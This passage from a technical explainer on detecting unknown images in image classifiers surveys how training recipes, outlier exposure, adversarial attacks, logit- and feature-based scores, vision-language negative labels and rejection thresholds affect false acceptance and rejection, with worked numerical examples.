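These comparisons often varied the network's design along with its training. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, kept the design fixed. They collected 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, trained on ImageNet in different ways, with none tuned to detect unknown images. They scored each version with 21 detection methods, which the next section describes, on eight sets of unknown images. Two sets were near unknowns, three were far, and two, of handwritten digits and clothing, were farther still. The eighth contained artificial images that imitate faults such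 as sensor failure.

The original training recipe gives an accuracy of 76.19%. Up to that level, detection improved with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above it, the correlation was −0.082. Over all the networks it was 0.04, so accuracy alone is almost no help in predicting how well a ResNet-50 will separate unknown images.

The average decline is slight, but individual networks differ widely. The table gives the best and worst detection in each family, as AUROC averaged over all methods and image sets, with accuracy in brackets.

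| Training family | Networks | Best detection | Worst detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15 | Zero attack strength: 88.9% (75.9%) | Strongest attack: 70.6% (54.6%) |
| Data augmentation | 22 | AugMix: 89.7% (77.6%) | CutMix: 79.7% (78.6%) |
| Contrastive training, which pulls the features of related images together | 7 | SimCLRv2: 88.0% (75.0%) | SupCon: 79.0% (77.4%) |
| Improved recipes, which combine several techniques | 10 | timm A2: 86.7% (79.9%) | TorchVision 2: 74.3% (80.9%) |

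Adversarial training at zero strength is ordinary training, so 88.9% is a fair reference point. Networks trained against stronger attacks make up most of the rising part of the curve, because their accuracy and detection performance fell together. At a moderate strength, accuracy was 70.5% and AUROC was 86.0%.

Augmentation that keeps the label did little harm and may have helped slightly. AugMix scored 0.8 points above the reference, a small difference given the standard deviation of about 10 points across methods and image sets. MixUp fell to 84.1% and CutMix to 79.7%, although both increased classification accuracy. RegMixup, which trains on blended images in addition to ordinary ones, scored 88.1%. Blending seems to hurt most when it replaces training on whole photographs with a single label.

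TorchVision 2 combines MixUp, CutMix, label smoothing and other techniques. It was the most accurate of the 56 networks, but only one other network was worse at detecting unknown images.

To see why accuracy should matter at all, split the known-class images into those the classifier labels correctly and those it gets wrong. If A is accuracy,

AUROC = A·AUROC_correct + (1 − A)·AUROC_wrong

where each term compares unknown images with one of these two groups. For the top softmax probability, Krumpl and colleagues report 90.7% for the correctly labelled images and 67.7% for the others. Images that a classifier gets wrong tend to have low top probabilities, so they are easy to confuse with unknown ones.

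If those two figures stayed the same, raising accuracy from 76% to 81% would increase AUROC by about one point, from 85.2% to 86.3%. TorchVision 2 raised accuracy by about that much, but its average AUROC was almost 15 points below the reference, so its training must have changed the scores themselves.

Krumpl and colleagues looked for the cause in the features, the numbers from which the network's last layer computes the logits. The features became less spread out and the feature vectors shorter from the original network to MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2, in that order. The fraction of features close to zero was more than a hundred times higher in TorchVision 2 than in the original.

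Shorter feature vectors tend to give smaller logits. Each known-class image's highest logit then falls into a narrow range that overlaps more with the range for unknown images. This is consistent with training on blended targets, because a very high logit for either class doesn't lower the loss when the target is "70% shoe, 30% bag".

Because of the overlap, anyone who reviews rejected images would have to look through many from known classes. With photographs from the nature site iNaturalist as the unknown images and the highest logit as the score, FPR95 was 31% for the original network, 58% for MixUp, 71% for CutMix and 78% for TorchVision 2. This is presumably the share of known-class images rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of unknown images, because Krumpl and colleagues used a framework that counts unknown images as positives. On that reading, in a stream of 10,000 images with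 an unknown share of 1%, the original network would reject about 3,000 known-class images to catch 95 unknown ones, and TorchVision 2 would reject about 7,700.

Scores that measure distances between features, or use statistics from several layers, were less affected. The particular pairing of training and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the training alone and 7% for the score alone. An engineer who changes the training recipe therefore needs to test the rejection score again, even if accuracy has improved.

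Calibration also predicted detection poorly. Calibration error had a rank correlation of −0.17 with AUROC overall, and almost all of that correlation came from the adversarially trained networks. This counts against the calibration argument, at least among networks of one design.

The results of Vaze and colleagues may still be right for the changes they studied. A larger ResNet probably separates unknown images better than a smaller one, and improving a badly trained network probably helps too. But the pattern does not extend to every technique that increases accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues also ran a small test on four vision transformers, a newer type of network, and found higher accuracy without better detection.

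### Training on examples of unknown images

Outlier exposure deals with unknown images directly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, take a trained classifier and continue its training on two streams of images, one of known classes and one of varied photographs that belong to none of them. The loss is

E_known[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ·E_outlier[ −(1/K)·Σ_k log p_k(x′) ]

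where K is the number of known classes. The second term is smallest when every class gets the probability 1/K, so the network learns to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it sees an outlier x′. In the first section's example, the dog had probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, which would make the second term 1.84. Its minimum for three classes is log 3, or 1.10. If training reached that minimum, the dog's unknown score would rise from 0.16 to 0.67, far above the threshold of 0.10.

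For images they set λ to 0.5, having chosen it so that accuracy barely changed. The gains were large:

| Known classes | AUROC before | AUROC after | False rejection rate before | False rejection rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

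The false rejection rates are for a threshold that catches 95% of unknown images. If 1% of images were unknown, the CIFAR-10 classifier would reject about 940 of 9,900 known-class images instead of about 3,460. Even at this lower rate, only about 9% of the rejected images would be unknown.

How far the benefit extends depends on the outliers used in training. When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new kinds of unknown image no better than before. Training with real photographs did help with some quite different images. For example, a house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could also detect emojis and letters from street signs.

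Wang and colleagues are more sceptical of outlier exposure, which was the best method on their small benchmarks but did poorly on large ones. They attributed its earlier success largely to overlap between the training outliers and the unknown images in the tests, and measured that overlap by the distance between features. They also found it hard to choose outliers that cover everything a classifier with many classes might be given.

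Some of that overlap was built into the benchmarks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) report that in the previous version of OpenOOD, their widely used test suite, the training outliers and the test unknowns shared classes, so the network could learn to recognise those classes. The new version, *OpenOOD v1.5*, keeps the two sets of classes separate.

Training outliers can still resemble the test images when the two sets share no classes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers from a set related to Tiny ImageNet but with different classes. Its AUROC was 99.97% on unknown images from Tiny ImageNet and 90.6% on those from CIFAR-100, though researchers count both as near unknowns. The classifier had probably learned both that the subjects were unfamiliar and something about how Tiny ImageNet pictures look.

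Outlier exposure therefore works better when the share of unknown images rises than when a new kind of unknown image appears. If a shopping site trains its classifier with pet photos as outliers, any additional pet photos that users upload will mostly get high unknown scores, but the training may help much less if users switch to uploading belts and scarves. Engineers can update the outlier set with unlabelled images from the stream, which a later section covers.

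### Attacks on rejection

Adversarial training protects the label of a known-class image, but an attacker may care more about whether the system rejects an image. Someone could alter a photograph of a banned product until the system accepts it as a bag, or alter ordinary photographs to flood the review queue.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues first tested this with points on a plane instead of photographs. Two regions represented known classes and two represented outliers, and they trained every network with outlier exposure. When they added adversarial training on the known classes alone, the network labeled points correctly throughout the attackable area around those classes, but the detector could still miss attacked points near the outliers. Adversarial training on the outliers alone left the known classes vulnerable. Only the network trained on attacked points of both kinds resisted both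 attacks.

Their tests on real images are less clear-cut. The figures below are AUROCs for a CIFAR-10 classifier with CIFAR-100 as the unknown images.

| Training | No attack | Known images attacked | Unknown images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 90.6% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| TRADES (known classes only) | 71.7% | 57.3% | 58.6% | 44.5% |
| HALO | 83.4% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 48.9% |

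HALO, their own method, combines TRADES with outlier exposure and also applies the stability penalty to the outliers. TRADES alone gave partial protection, so adversarially training the classifier can help detection somewhat. But 58.6% is not much better than guessing, and when both groups were attacked, even HALO was slightly worse than chance. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) also cites earlier work in which adversarially trained defences performed poorly on attacked unknown images.

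Most people who upload a picture of a dog aren't attacking the classifier, so the "no attack" column is the relevant one for them. In that column, outlier exposure was 19 points better than TRADES and 7 points better than HALO.

### What robust training does buy

Robust training should reduce false rejections when the known classes change in appearance. A blurred shoe in the first section had an unknown score of 0.30, so the system rejected it at the threshold of 0.10. If training on blurred photographs raised the shoe's top probability from 70% to 95%, its score would fall to 0.05 and the system would accept it with the right label.

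The best evidence that training for robustness helps with unknown images is indirect. *OpenOOD v1.5* tests what Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum detection, in which blurred or restyled images of known classes still count as known. A system does well only if it gives these images lower unknown scores than it gives images of new classes. Every method tested did much worse on this task than on the standard one, and data augmentation improved the results.

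That is consistent with augmentation reducing false rejections, but the ranking could also have improved because the unknown images received higher scores. A direct test would set a fixed threshold using clear photographs, then count how many blurred known-class images each network rejects.

The type of augmentation matters here too. The work that Zhang and colleagues cite for this benefit includes AugMix and RegMixup but not plain MixUp or CutMix. AugMix and RegMixup also stayed close to the reference in the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues. Training that blends images heavily could help a network label blurred shoes but make clear shoes harder to tell from dogs.

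Robust training, if it helps at all, helps most when unknown images are rare. Suppose bad lighting raises the false rejection rate to 15%, robust training lowers it to 8%, and the false acceptance rate stays at 50%. Per 10,000 images, robust training then prevents 693 reviews if 1% of the images are unknown and 350 if 50% are. The system still accepts half of the unknown images in both cases.

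## How does a classifier recognise an unknown image, and how well?

A classifier can accept fewer unknown images without rejecting more ordinary ones only with a better unknown score. Most published scores are formulas applied to an already trained network, so engineers can swap one for another without retraining. Some formulas use the logits, and others use the features from which the last layer computes them. Models trained on pictures and text together can also compare the image with words.

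### Scores from the logits

The baseline score of Hendrycks and Gimpel, 1 minus the top softmax probability, depends only on the differences between logits, as the two dogs in the first section showed. The energy score, which Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020), keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The largest logit usually dominates the sum, so the energy is close to −max z_k. Some systems use −max z_k instead, which researchers call the maximum-logit score.

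Here are some invented logits for the three-category shopping site:

| Photograph | Logits (shoe, dress, bag) | Top probability | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear shoe | 10, 5, 4 | 99.1% | 0.009 | −10.0 |
| A blurred shoe | 6, 5, 3 | 70.5% | 0.295 | −6.3 |
| A dog | 4, −2, −3 | 99.7% | 0.003 | −4.0 |
| A roller skate | 9, 4, 3 | 99.1% | 0.009 | −9.0 |

For the dog, the exponentials are 54.60, 0.14 and 0.05, which add up to 54.78. The probability of "shoe" is 54.60/54.78, or 99.7%, and the energy is −log 54.78, or −4.0.

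The classifier labels the dog more confidently than the clear shoe, so any softmax threshold that rejects the dog also rejects both shoes. An energy threshold of −5 rejects the dog and keeps both shoes. Neither score flags the roller skate as unknown, because its logits are too similar to those of a real shoe.

The energy score works only if known-class images get larger logits than unknown ones. Ordinary training doesn't require this, because adding 100 to every logit of an image leaves the training loss unchanged. Many networks still learn larger logits for known-class images, but this depends on how the network is trained.

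### Scores from distances between features

Distance scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. The simplest is the distance to the k-th nearest training image. It requires no assumption about how the features of a class are distributed, but the system has to store the features of all the training images, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million.

The Mahalanobis score needs only an average feature vector μ_c for each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within classes. With φ(x) for the features of image x, the distance to class c is

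d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

and the unknown score is the smallest of these distances. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which training images hardly vary. Suppose shoes have a variance of 4 along one feature and 0.25 along another. A photograph 3 units from the average shoe along the first feature has a distance of 9/4, or 2.25. A photograph 2 units away along the second has a distance of 4/0.25, or 16, so it counts as far more unusual. Müller and Hein's version, *Mahalanobis++* (2025), first rescales all feature vectors to the same length.

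*The Extreme Value Machine* (Rudd, Jain and colleagues, 2018) draws a separate boundary around each training image. For a photograph of a shoe, the program finds the nearest training images from other classes and halves their distances. It then fits a Weibull distribution to these half-distances. The choice comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of minima and maxima: under mild conditions, the smallest of many values that cannot fall below some limit approximately follows a Weibull distribution. The fit gives a scale λ_i and a shape κ_i for training image x_i, and the estimated probability that a new image x lies inside its boundary is

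Ψ_i(x) = exp( −(‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖ / λ_i)^κ_i )

Each class gets the highest value among its training images. If no class gets a value above the threshold, the system rejects the image.

With λ = 3 and κ = 2, an image at distance 1 gets a score of 0.89 and an image at distance 6 gets 0.02. If the nearest dresses and bags were twice as far away, λ would be 6 and the image at distance 6 would get 0.37. The boundary is therefore tight between similar classes and loose where the training set has nothing nearby, so an unknown object in these empty regions may be accepted. Jafarzadeh and colleagues tested their monitoring methods on both the extreme value machine and softmax. The two large 2026 comparisons discussed below don't include the extreme value machine, so it is unclear how it ranks against newer scores on ImageNet.

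### Results on ImageNet

In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) compared ten existing scores and one of their own on 11 public networks trained on ImageNet. The near unknowns come from SSB-hard, a set of related classes in the larger ImageNet database, and NINCO, a hand-checked set. The far unknowns are wildlife photographs from iNaturalist, close-ups of textures, and the varied photographs of OpenImage-O. The table averages over the 11 networks and gives the false acceptance rate at a threshold that rejects 5% of known-class images. The last column gives the average AUROC on each score's worst and best network.

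| Score | Near: AUROC | Near: false acceptance | Far: AUROC | Far: false acceptance | AUROC, worst to best network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 77.2% | 73% | 85.2% | 54% | 77.5–89.4% |
| Maximum logit | 75.5% | 71% | 84.4% | 50% | 72.1–90.3% |
| Energy | 71.8% | 73% | 78.5% | 57% | 52.5–90.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 77% | 89.7% | 44% | 69.2–92.7% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 79.9% | 64% | 92.3% | 34% | 72.0–94.5% |
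| VarRatio | 82.0% | 60% | 93.8% | 29% | 81.5–94.6% |

VarRatio, Lee and Kang's own score, is the logarithm of an image's distance to the nearest class minus the logarithm of the variance of its distances to all classes. A known-class image is usually close to one class and far from most others, so its distances vary a lot. An unknown image tends to be at a similar distance from all of them. The formula has no constant to tune.

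Even VarRatio accepts 60% of near unknowns on average. The best network, ConvNeXtV2-B, does better, but its results depend heavily on the kind of unknown image. With VarRatio it accepts 1% of the iNaturalist photographs, 25% of NINCO and 49% of SSB-hard. In a stream of 10,000 images with an unknown share of 25%, it would accept about 28, 614 or 1,216 of the 2,500 unknown images, depending on which of these datasets they came from.

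*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that researchers divided the "near" and "far" sets used with ImageNet by how hard they are to detect rather than strictly by similarity of meaning. Results are therefore worse on the near sets partly because of how the sets were divided.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test made from ImageNet's labelling mistakes. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a label from the 1,000 classes. Annotators examined these using a multimodal language model and reverse image search, and kept 655 that clearly showed something outside those classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

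Across 21 scores and eight networks, the best pairing of score and network still accepted 64.4% of these images. On EVA-02, one of the eight networks, the best score accepted 1.2% of plant photographs from iNaturalist, 17% of NINCO and 65% of the new set. Those figures use whichever score worked best on each set, so an operator who had to choose one in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

The new images are hard to detect because people had already mistaken them for a known class, and because they come from the same collection as the known images, so a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. The 65% false acceptance rate therefore applies to unusually deceptive images, and most sites would see fewer of them.

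Older test sets can make detectors look worse than they are, because some of their "unknown" images contain a known class. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 sets with small subsets that other researchers had cleaned by hand. With EVA-02, the average false acceptance rate was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned subsets. For one set of wildlife photographs, the rate was 40% on the full set and 15% on the cleaned subset.

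### The best score depends on the network and the images

Of the six scores in Lee and Kang's results table, the energy score had the widest AUROC range, from 90.4% on ConvNeXtV2-B to 52.5%, barely above chance, on a ResNet-50 trained with the newer of two public recipes. On a ResNet-50 trained with the older recipe, it reached 83.6%. The newer ResNet-50 appears to be the network that Krumpl and colleagues call TorchVision 2, whose short feature vectors tend to produce small logits. Switching from the older recipe to the newer one lowered the AUROC of the top softmax probability by less than four points and that of VarRatio by less than half a point.

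ASH, which sets many of a network's feature values to zero and adjusts the rest, can do even worse. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 45.4% for ASH on a small Swin transformer, which is worse than guessing. Using the top softmax probability as the score gave 82.5% on the same network.

Rankings also depend on the kind of unknown image. On the ResNet-50 with the older recipe, Lee and Kang measured an AUROC on textures of 98.8% for Mahalanobis++ and 80.4% for the top softmax probability. On SSB-hard, softmax did better, with 72.1% against 65.1% for Mahalanobis++. An operator who chose Mahalanobis++ when most unknown images were far could end up with the worse score if near unknowns replaced them. An average over published test sets is therefore a poor guide, and engineers should test a score on their own network with several kinds of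 unknown image.

### Detectors that learn the dataset

Some engineers fit a score to examples of unknown images. They usually test it by splitting a set of unknown images in half, fitting the score on one half and measuring its AUROC on the other. A high AUROC on the second half shows that the score hasn't merely memorised individual photographs, but it could still have learned what that one dataset looks like rather than what unknown images have in common.

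Lee and Kang measured the difference. They fitted each score in the usual way, then fitted it again on other sets of unknown images and tested it on exactly the same photographs as before. These are the average AUROCs:

| What the score uses | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, unseen dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, with no fitting | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
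| 13 summary measures, linear fit | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| All features, linear fit | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

On ImageNet, fitting a score to all the features seemed to add nearly ten points, but only about a quarter of that gain remained on an unseen dataset. On CIFAR-100, the fitted score ended up worse than VarRatio. At a fixed threshold, the ImageNet score accepted 5% of unknown images in the usual test and 35% on a new dataset. The CIFAR-100 score accepted 26% and 80%, respectively.

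To find the cause, Lee and Kang fitted two versions of a score to the same numbers, mainly an image's distances to every class. One version received the distances in a fixed class order. The other received them sorted from smallest to largest, which hides which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the gap between the usual test and the unseen dataset was 8.3 points with the fixed order and 3.1 points with the sorted distances. A set of plant photographs, for example, might lie near a few classes, and a score that can identify those classes can learn to recognise the set.

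Adding parameters mattered less. With the same 13 summary measures as input, increasing the parameters from 13 to about 540,000 lowered the AUROC on unseen datasets only slightly, from 90.2% to 89.8%.

The geometry explains much of this. Let Δ_t be the vector from the average known-class image to the average image in unknown dataset t, measured in units that account for the spread of the features. A linear score fitted to dataset t points along Δ_t. If it is fitted to other datasets instead, it points along their average direction, at an angle θ_t to Δ_t. The loss of separation is

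‖Δ_t‖·(1 − cos θ_t)

When the two directions are the same, no separation is lost. In the ImageNet experiments, the average cosine between them was 0.91 for inputs that hide the class order and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it, so a fit using inputs that reveal the order would lose more than half its separation on a typical new dataset. Across 274 combinations of input and network, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured gaps.

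The usual test is the better guide if only the share of unknown images changes, but the unseen-dataset test is better if users start uploading a new kind of image. More varied fitting data helps. For the version with the class order, the ImageNet AUROC on unseen datasets rose from 84.8% with one fitting dataset to 90.1% with four. Choosing a single constant on a standard validation set was also safe, with almost no gap on either benchmark.

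### What known images alone can't teach

More training photographs of shoes, dresses and bags won't necessarily solve the problem either. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied methods that see only known-class images in training and must then label or reject images from a mixture of known and unknown ones. Let D be such a mixture, S a sample of n known-class images, and A(S) the decision rule that method A produces from the sample. Detection is learnable if some method satisfies

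E_S[ R_D(A(S)) ] − min_h R_D(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

for every mixture D under consideration. R_D is the expected error on the mixture, and the minimum is over all decision rules h available to the method. In words, the method must approach the best available rule as the training set grows, at a rate that holds whatever the unknown images turn out to be.

Fang and colleagues proved that no method can do this if every mixture is possible, leaving aside trivial cases in which all available rules reject the same images. An invented example shows why. Suppose a tenth of the known images are close-ups of leather from bags, and all the unknown images are identical-looking close-ups of belts. If the classifier makes no other errors, the best rule depends on the unknown share:

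| Decision on leather close-ups | Error at π = 1% | Error at π = 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Accept as bags | 1% | 50% |
| Reject | 9.9% | 5% |

The training set contains only bags, so it looks the same in both cases. The method therefore has no basis for choosing between the rules, and more photographs of bags wouldn't help.

The problem can remain even if known and unknown images never look alike. Any finite training set leaves out some kinds of shoe, so an image unlike any of the training examples could be an unfamiliar shoe or an unknown object, and there is no way to tell which from the training data. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for this setting, under conditions that include an unlimited range of possible images and a limited family of rules.

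A method can learn to detect unknown images under certain assumptions. In one case, there are finitely many possible images, known and unknown images don't overlap, and the method can use almost any rule. In another, known and unknown images together cover the whole range of possible images without large gaps or sharp concentrations, the family of rules is limited, and one of those rules separates the two groups perfectly. The method can then look for a rule that fits the known images while accepting as little else as possible.

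The theorem leaves open the possibility that detectors work on real photographs, but their success depends on facts about the unknown images that known-class images can't establish. Energy relies on unknown images getting smaller logits, and Mahalanobis relies on their features lying outside the clusters formed by the known classes. Outlier exposure relies on future unknown images resembling the collected examples. These assumptions can hold for one stream and fail for another.

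### Comparing an image with words

Vision-language models use information from outside the list of known classes. Models such as CLIP and SigLIP train on captioned pictures of a huge range of objects, and learn to give an image and its matching text similar features. To classify an image, the model compares its features with those of every label on a list and returns the closest label. Engineers can change the list without retraining the model.

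The list of class names still makes the classifier closed-set. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested six vision-language models on ImageNet, first with all 1,000 labels and then with the correct label removed for each photograph. At thresholds that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first test, only 46% to 58% of accepted answers were correct. This share depends on the test's mix of images, but it implies that the models accepted roughly 53% to 69% of photographs whose label was missing. When Miller and colleagues added related class names to the list, both accuracy and rejection got worse, so a longer list isn't a simple remedy.

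NegLabel, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (2024), adds labels that serve only as grounds for rejection. For an image x and a label t, let a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t)/0.01), where cos is the similarity of their features. The score is the known labels' share of the total:

s(x) = Σ_known a(x, t) / [ Σ_known a(x, t) + Σ_negative a(x, t) ]

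and the unknown score is 1 − s(x). Suppose a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.25 with "shoe", much less with the other known labels, and 0.30 with the negative label "dog". The difference of 0.05 makes the term for "dog" e⁵, or about 148 times as large as the term for "shoe". The known labels' share is then only 0.7%, so the system rejects the image. If "dog" were missing and the closest negative label were "teapot", with a similarity of 0.20, the known share would be 99.3% and the system would accept the dog as a shoe.

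The original method takes its negative labels from WordNet, a dictionary of English organised by meaning, and keeps those least similar to the known labels. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared this with asking GPT-5.4 for 20 close relatives of each known class. The false acceptance rates below are averages over eight vision-language models, at a threshold that rejects 5% of known-class images.

| Negative labels | iNaturalist plants | NINCO | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
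|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 1.2% | 44.9% | 74.6% |
| Close relatives from GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.4% | 58.6% |
| Both lists | 5.2% | 40.7% | 58.8% |
| The correct names of the unknown objects | not available | 5.3% | 13.8% |

WordNet labels work well for far unknowns, and GPT-5.4's labels work better for the hardest near ones. The bottom row requires the names of the unknown objects in advance, so it isn't a usable detector, but it shows that the models can usually tell these objects from the known classes once the right name is on the list. The best single model, SigLIP 2, accepted 6% of Fi-ImageNet-1k with the correct names and about 51% with the best list that an operator could have made beforehand.

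Other ways of choosing negative texts still leave a gap between near and far unknowns. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 84.2% on NINCO and 96.7% on textures. For far unknowns, *Vision Also You Need* (2026) has a multimodal model propose labels and keeps the one least similar to the known category. This could miss close relatives in the same way as WordNet. Some methods, including *TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), learn new negative labels from the incoming images. A later section covers these methods.

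### Naming an object and knowing that it is off the list

Multimodal language models such as GPT-4o don't need a list of negative labels, because they can write a name that isn't on the list they were given. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave four of these models all 1,000 ImageNet class names and told them to choose one. Human annotators had found none of the classes they were checking for in 1,345 of the test photographs. GPT-4o gave a name outside the list for 16.4% of these, compared with 5.3% of all the photographs. The rate ranged from 2.5% for InternVL3.5 to 42.5% for LLaVA-OneVision.

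These figures don't show how well the models can reject unknown images, because the prompt required them to choose from the list. A model that recognised a seagull but answered with the closest listed bird was following the prompt. An off-list answer could also be a synonym for a listed class, or wrong. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may recognise more objects and follow instructions better. A fair test would offer "none of these" as an answer and report false acceptances and false rejections separately.

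How the software handles off-list answers also matters. Kisel and colleagues replaced each one with the listed name closest to it in meaning. This makes sense for measuring accuracy on known classes, since it turns synonyms into valid answers. On the shopping site, the same step would turn a correct "dog" into "shoe", "dress" or "bag". The site could instead reject names that aren't close enough to any category, but it would then need a similarity threshold.

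Even when a model identifies an object correctly, the object may not clearly fit a known class. A roller skate, for example, belongs under "shoes" only if the site defines the category that way. People have similar trouble with ImageNet's class boundaries. Of 474 photographs that earlier annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet class, Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed 205 as unknown and found a known class in 197. They couldn't settle the other 72, even with reverse image search, a multimodal model's description and a third annotator for disputed cases.

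## Should the rejection threshold move with the unknown share?

An unknown score only ranks images, so someone still has to choose the threshold τ above which the system rejects them. Researchers usually set τ so that the system accepts 95% of known-class images, whatever the unknown share π. A site that wants to minimize total loss should lower τ as π rises, though it may have to raise τ if it has a fixed number of reviewers.

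### The cheapest threshold

Suppose that accepting an unknown image costs c_FA, rejecting a known-class image costs c_FR, and correct decisions cost nothing. Images like x reach the site from the known group with weight (1 − π)·P_known(x) and from the unknown group with weight π·P_unknown(x). The expected cost of accepting x is then proportional to π·P_unknown(x)·c_FA, and the expected cost of rejecting it to (1 − π)·P_known(x)·c_FR. Rejection is cheaper when

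P_unknown(x) / P_known(x) > ((1 − π)/π) · (c_FR/c_FA)

The left side is the likelihood ratio, written g(x) below. It measures how much more typical x is of unknown images than of known ones, and it doesn't depend on π. The right side is the cut-off. If the two costs are equal, the cut-off is 99 at π = 1%, 3 at π = 25% and 1 at π = 50%.

The loss from each type of error and the shares of known and unknown images affect the cut-off only through their product. If accepting an unknown image is 33 times as bad as rejecting a known one, the cut-off at π = 1% is 99/33, or 3, the same as when the two errors are equally bad and π = 25%.

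To see what this does to an actual threshold, suppose the unknown scores follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 0 for known-class images and at 2 for unknown ones. The AUROC is then 92%. The likelihood ratio at score s is exp(2s − 2), and setting it equal to the cut-off gives

τ = 1 + ½·log[ ((1 − π)/π) · (c_FR/c_FA) ]

With equal costs:

| Unknown share | Cut-off | Best threshold | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Total error |
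|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 0.95% |
| 25% | 3 | 1.55 | 33% | 6.1% | 12.7% |
| 50% | 1 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 15.9% |

Total error here is the fraction of all images that the system wrongly accepts or rejects. It does not yet count mislabelled shoes and dresses.

In the first row, where π = 1%, the best rule accepts nine out of ten unknown images, and its total error of 0.95% is barely better than the 1% the site would get by accepting everything. Rejection therefore helps very little at a low unknown share if both mistakes are equally bad. An operator who uses it anyway presumably thinks that letting a dog into the shoe listings is worse than sending a shoe to the review queue.

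The next table gives the total error when the share changes and nobody moves the threshold.

| Threshold | π = 1% | π = 25% | π = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.30 (best at 1%) | 0.95% | 22.6% | 45.2% |
| 1.55 (best at 25%) | 6.3% | 12.7% | 19.3% |
| 1.00 (best at 50%) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Keeping the threshold tuned for a 1% share when the share reaches 25% gives an error of about 23%, against 13% at the best threshold. An old threshold also adds errors when the share falls. If a craze for pet photographs ends and π drops from 25% to 1%, the old threshold makes more than six times as many errors as the best one, nearly all of them false rejections. The bottom row is constant because the two error rates are equal at τ = 1.00. This threshold is the cautious choice for someone who knows nothing about π, but it makes many more errors than necessary when unknown images are rare.

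The operator needs only a rough estimate of the unknown share π. If the true share is 25% and the operator believes it is 15%, the formula gives a threshold of 1.87, which results in a total error of 13.5%, less than one percentage point above the minimum. The threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds, so doubling the odds moves it by only 0.35.

A score that separates known from unknown images more clearly also reduces the error caused by an outdated threshold. With the unknown images' scores centred at 4 instead of 2, keeping the threshold set for π = 1% when π is 25% gives an error of 5.0%, compared with 1.9% at the best threshold. Keeping the old threshold then adds about three percentage points of error instead of ten.

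Moving the threshold can't help much when the kind of unknown image changes. Suppose near unknowns, with scores centred at 1, replace the original ones while π stays at 25%. The best threshold barely changes, from 1.55 to 1.60, but its false acceptance rate rises from 33% to 73%.

### When the classifier also mislabels known images

The derivation so far treats every accepted shoe as a success. In practice the classifier calls some shoes bags, and it may be cheaper to send a doubtful shoe to a person. For a stream with no unknown images, the answer is Chow's rule, which Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, trace to a 1970 paper by C. Chow. Let a wrong label cost 1 and a rejection cost c. Accepting image x has an expected cost of 1 − max p_k(x), the probability that the top label is wrong, so the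 system should reject when

1 − max p_k(x) > c

If a rejection is a fifth as bad as a wrong label, the system rejects every image whose top probability is below 80%. This assumes that the probabilities are accurate.

With unknown images in the stream, both reasons for rejecting apply at once. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the cheapest rule. They also allow a correct rejection to have a cost, such as the reviewer's time, written c_rev here. Comparing the expected costs of accepting and rejecting as before gives the rule to reject when

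[1 − max p_k(x)] + (c_FA − c_rev) · (π/(1 − π)) · g(x) > c_FR

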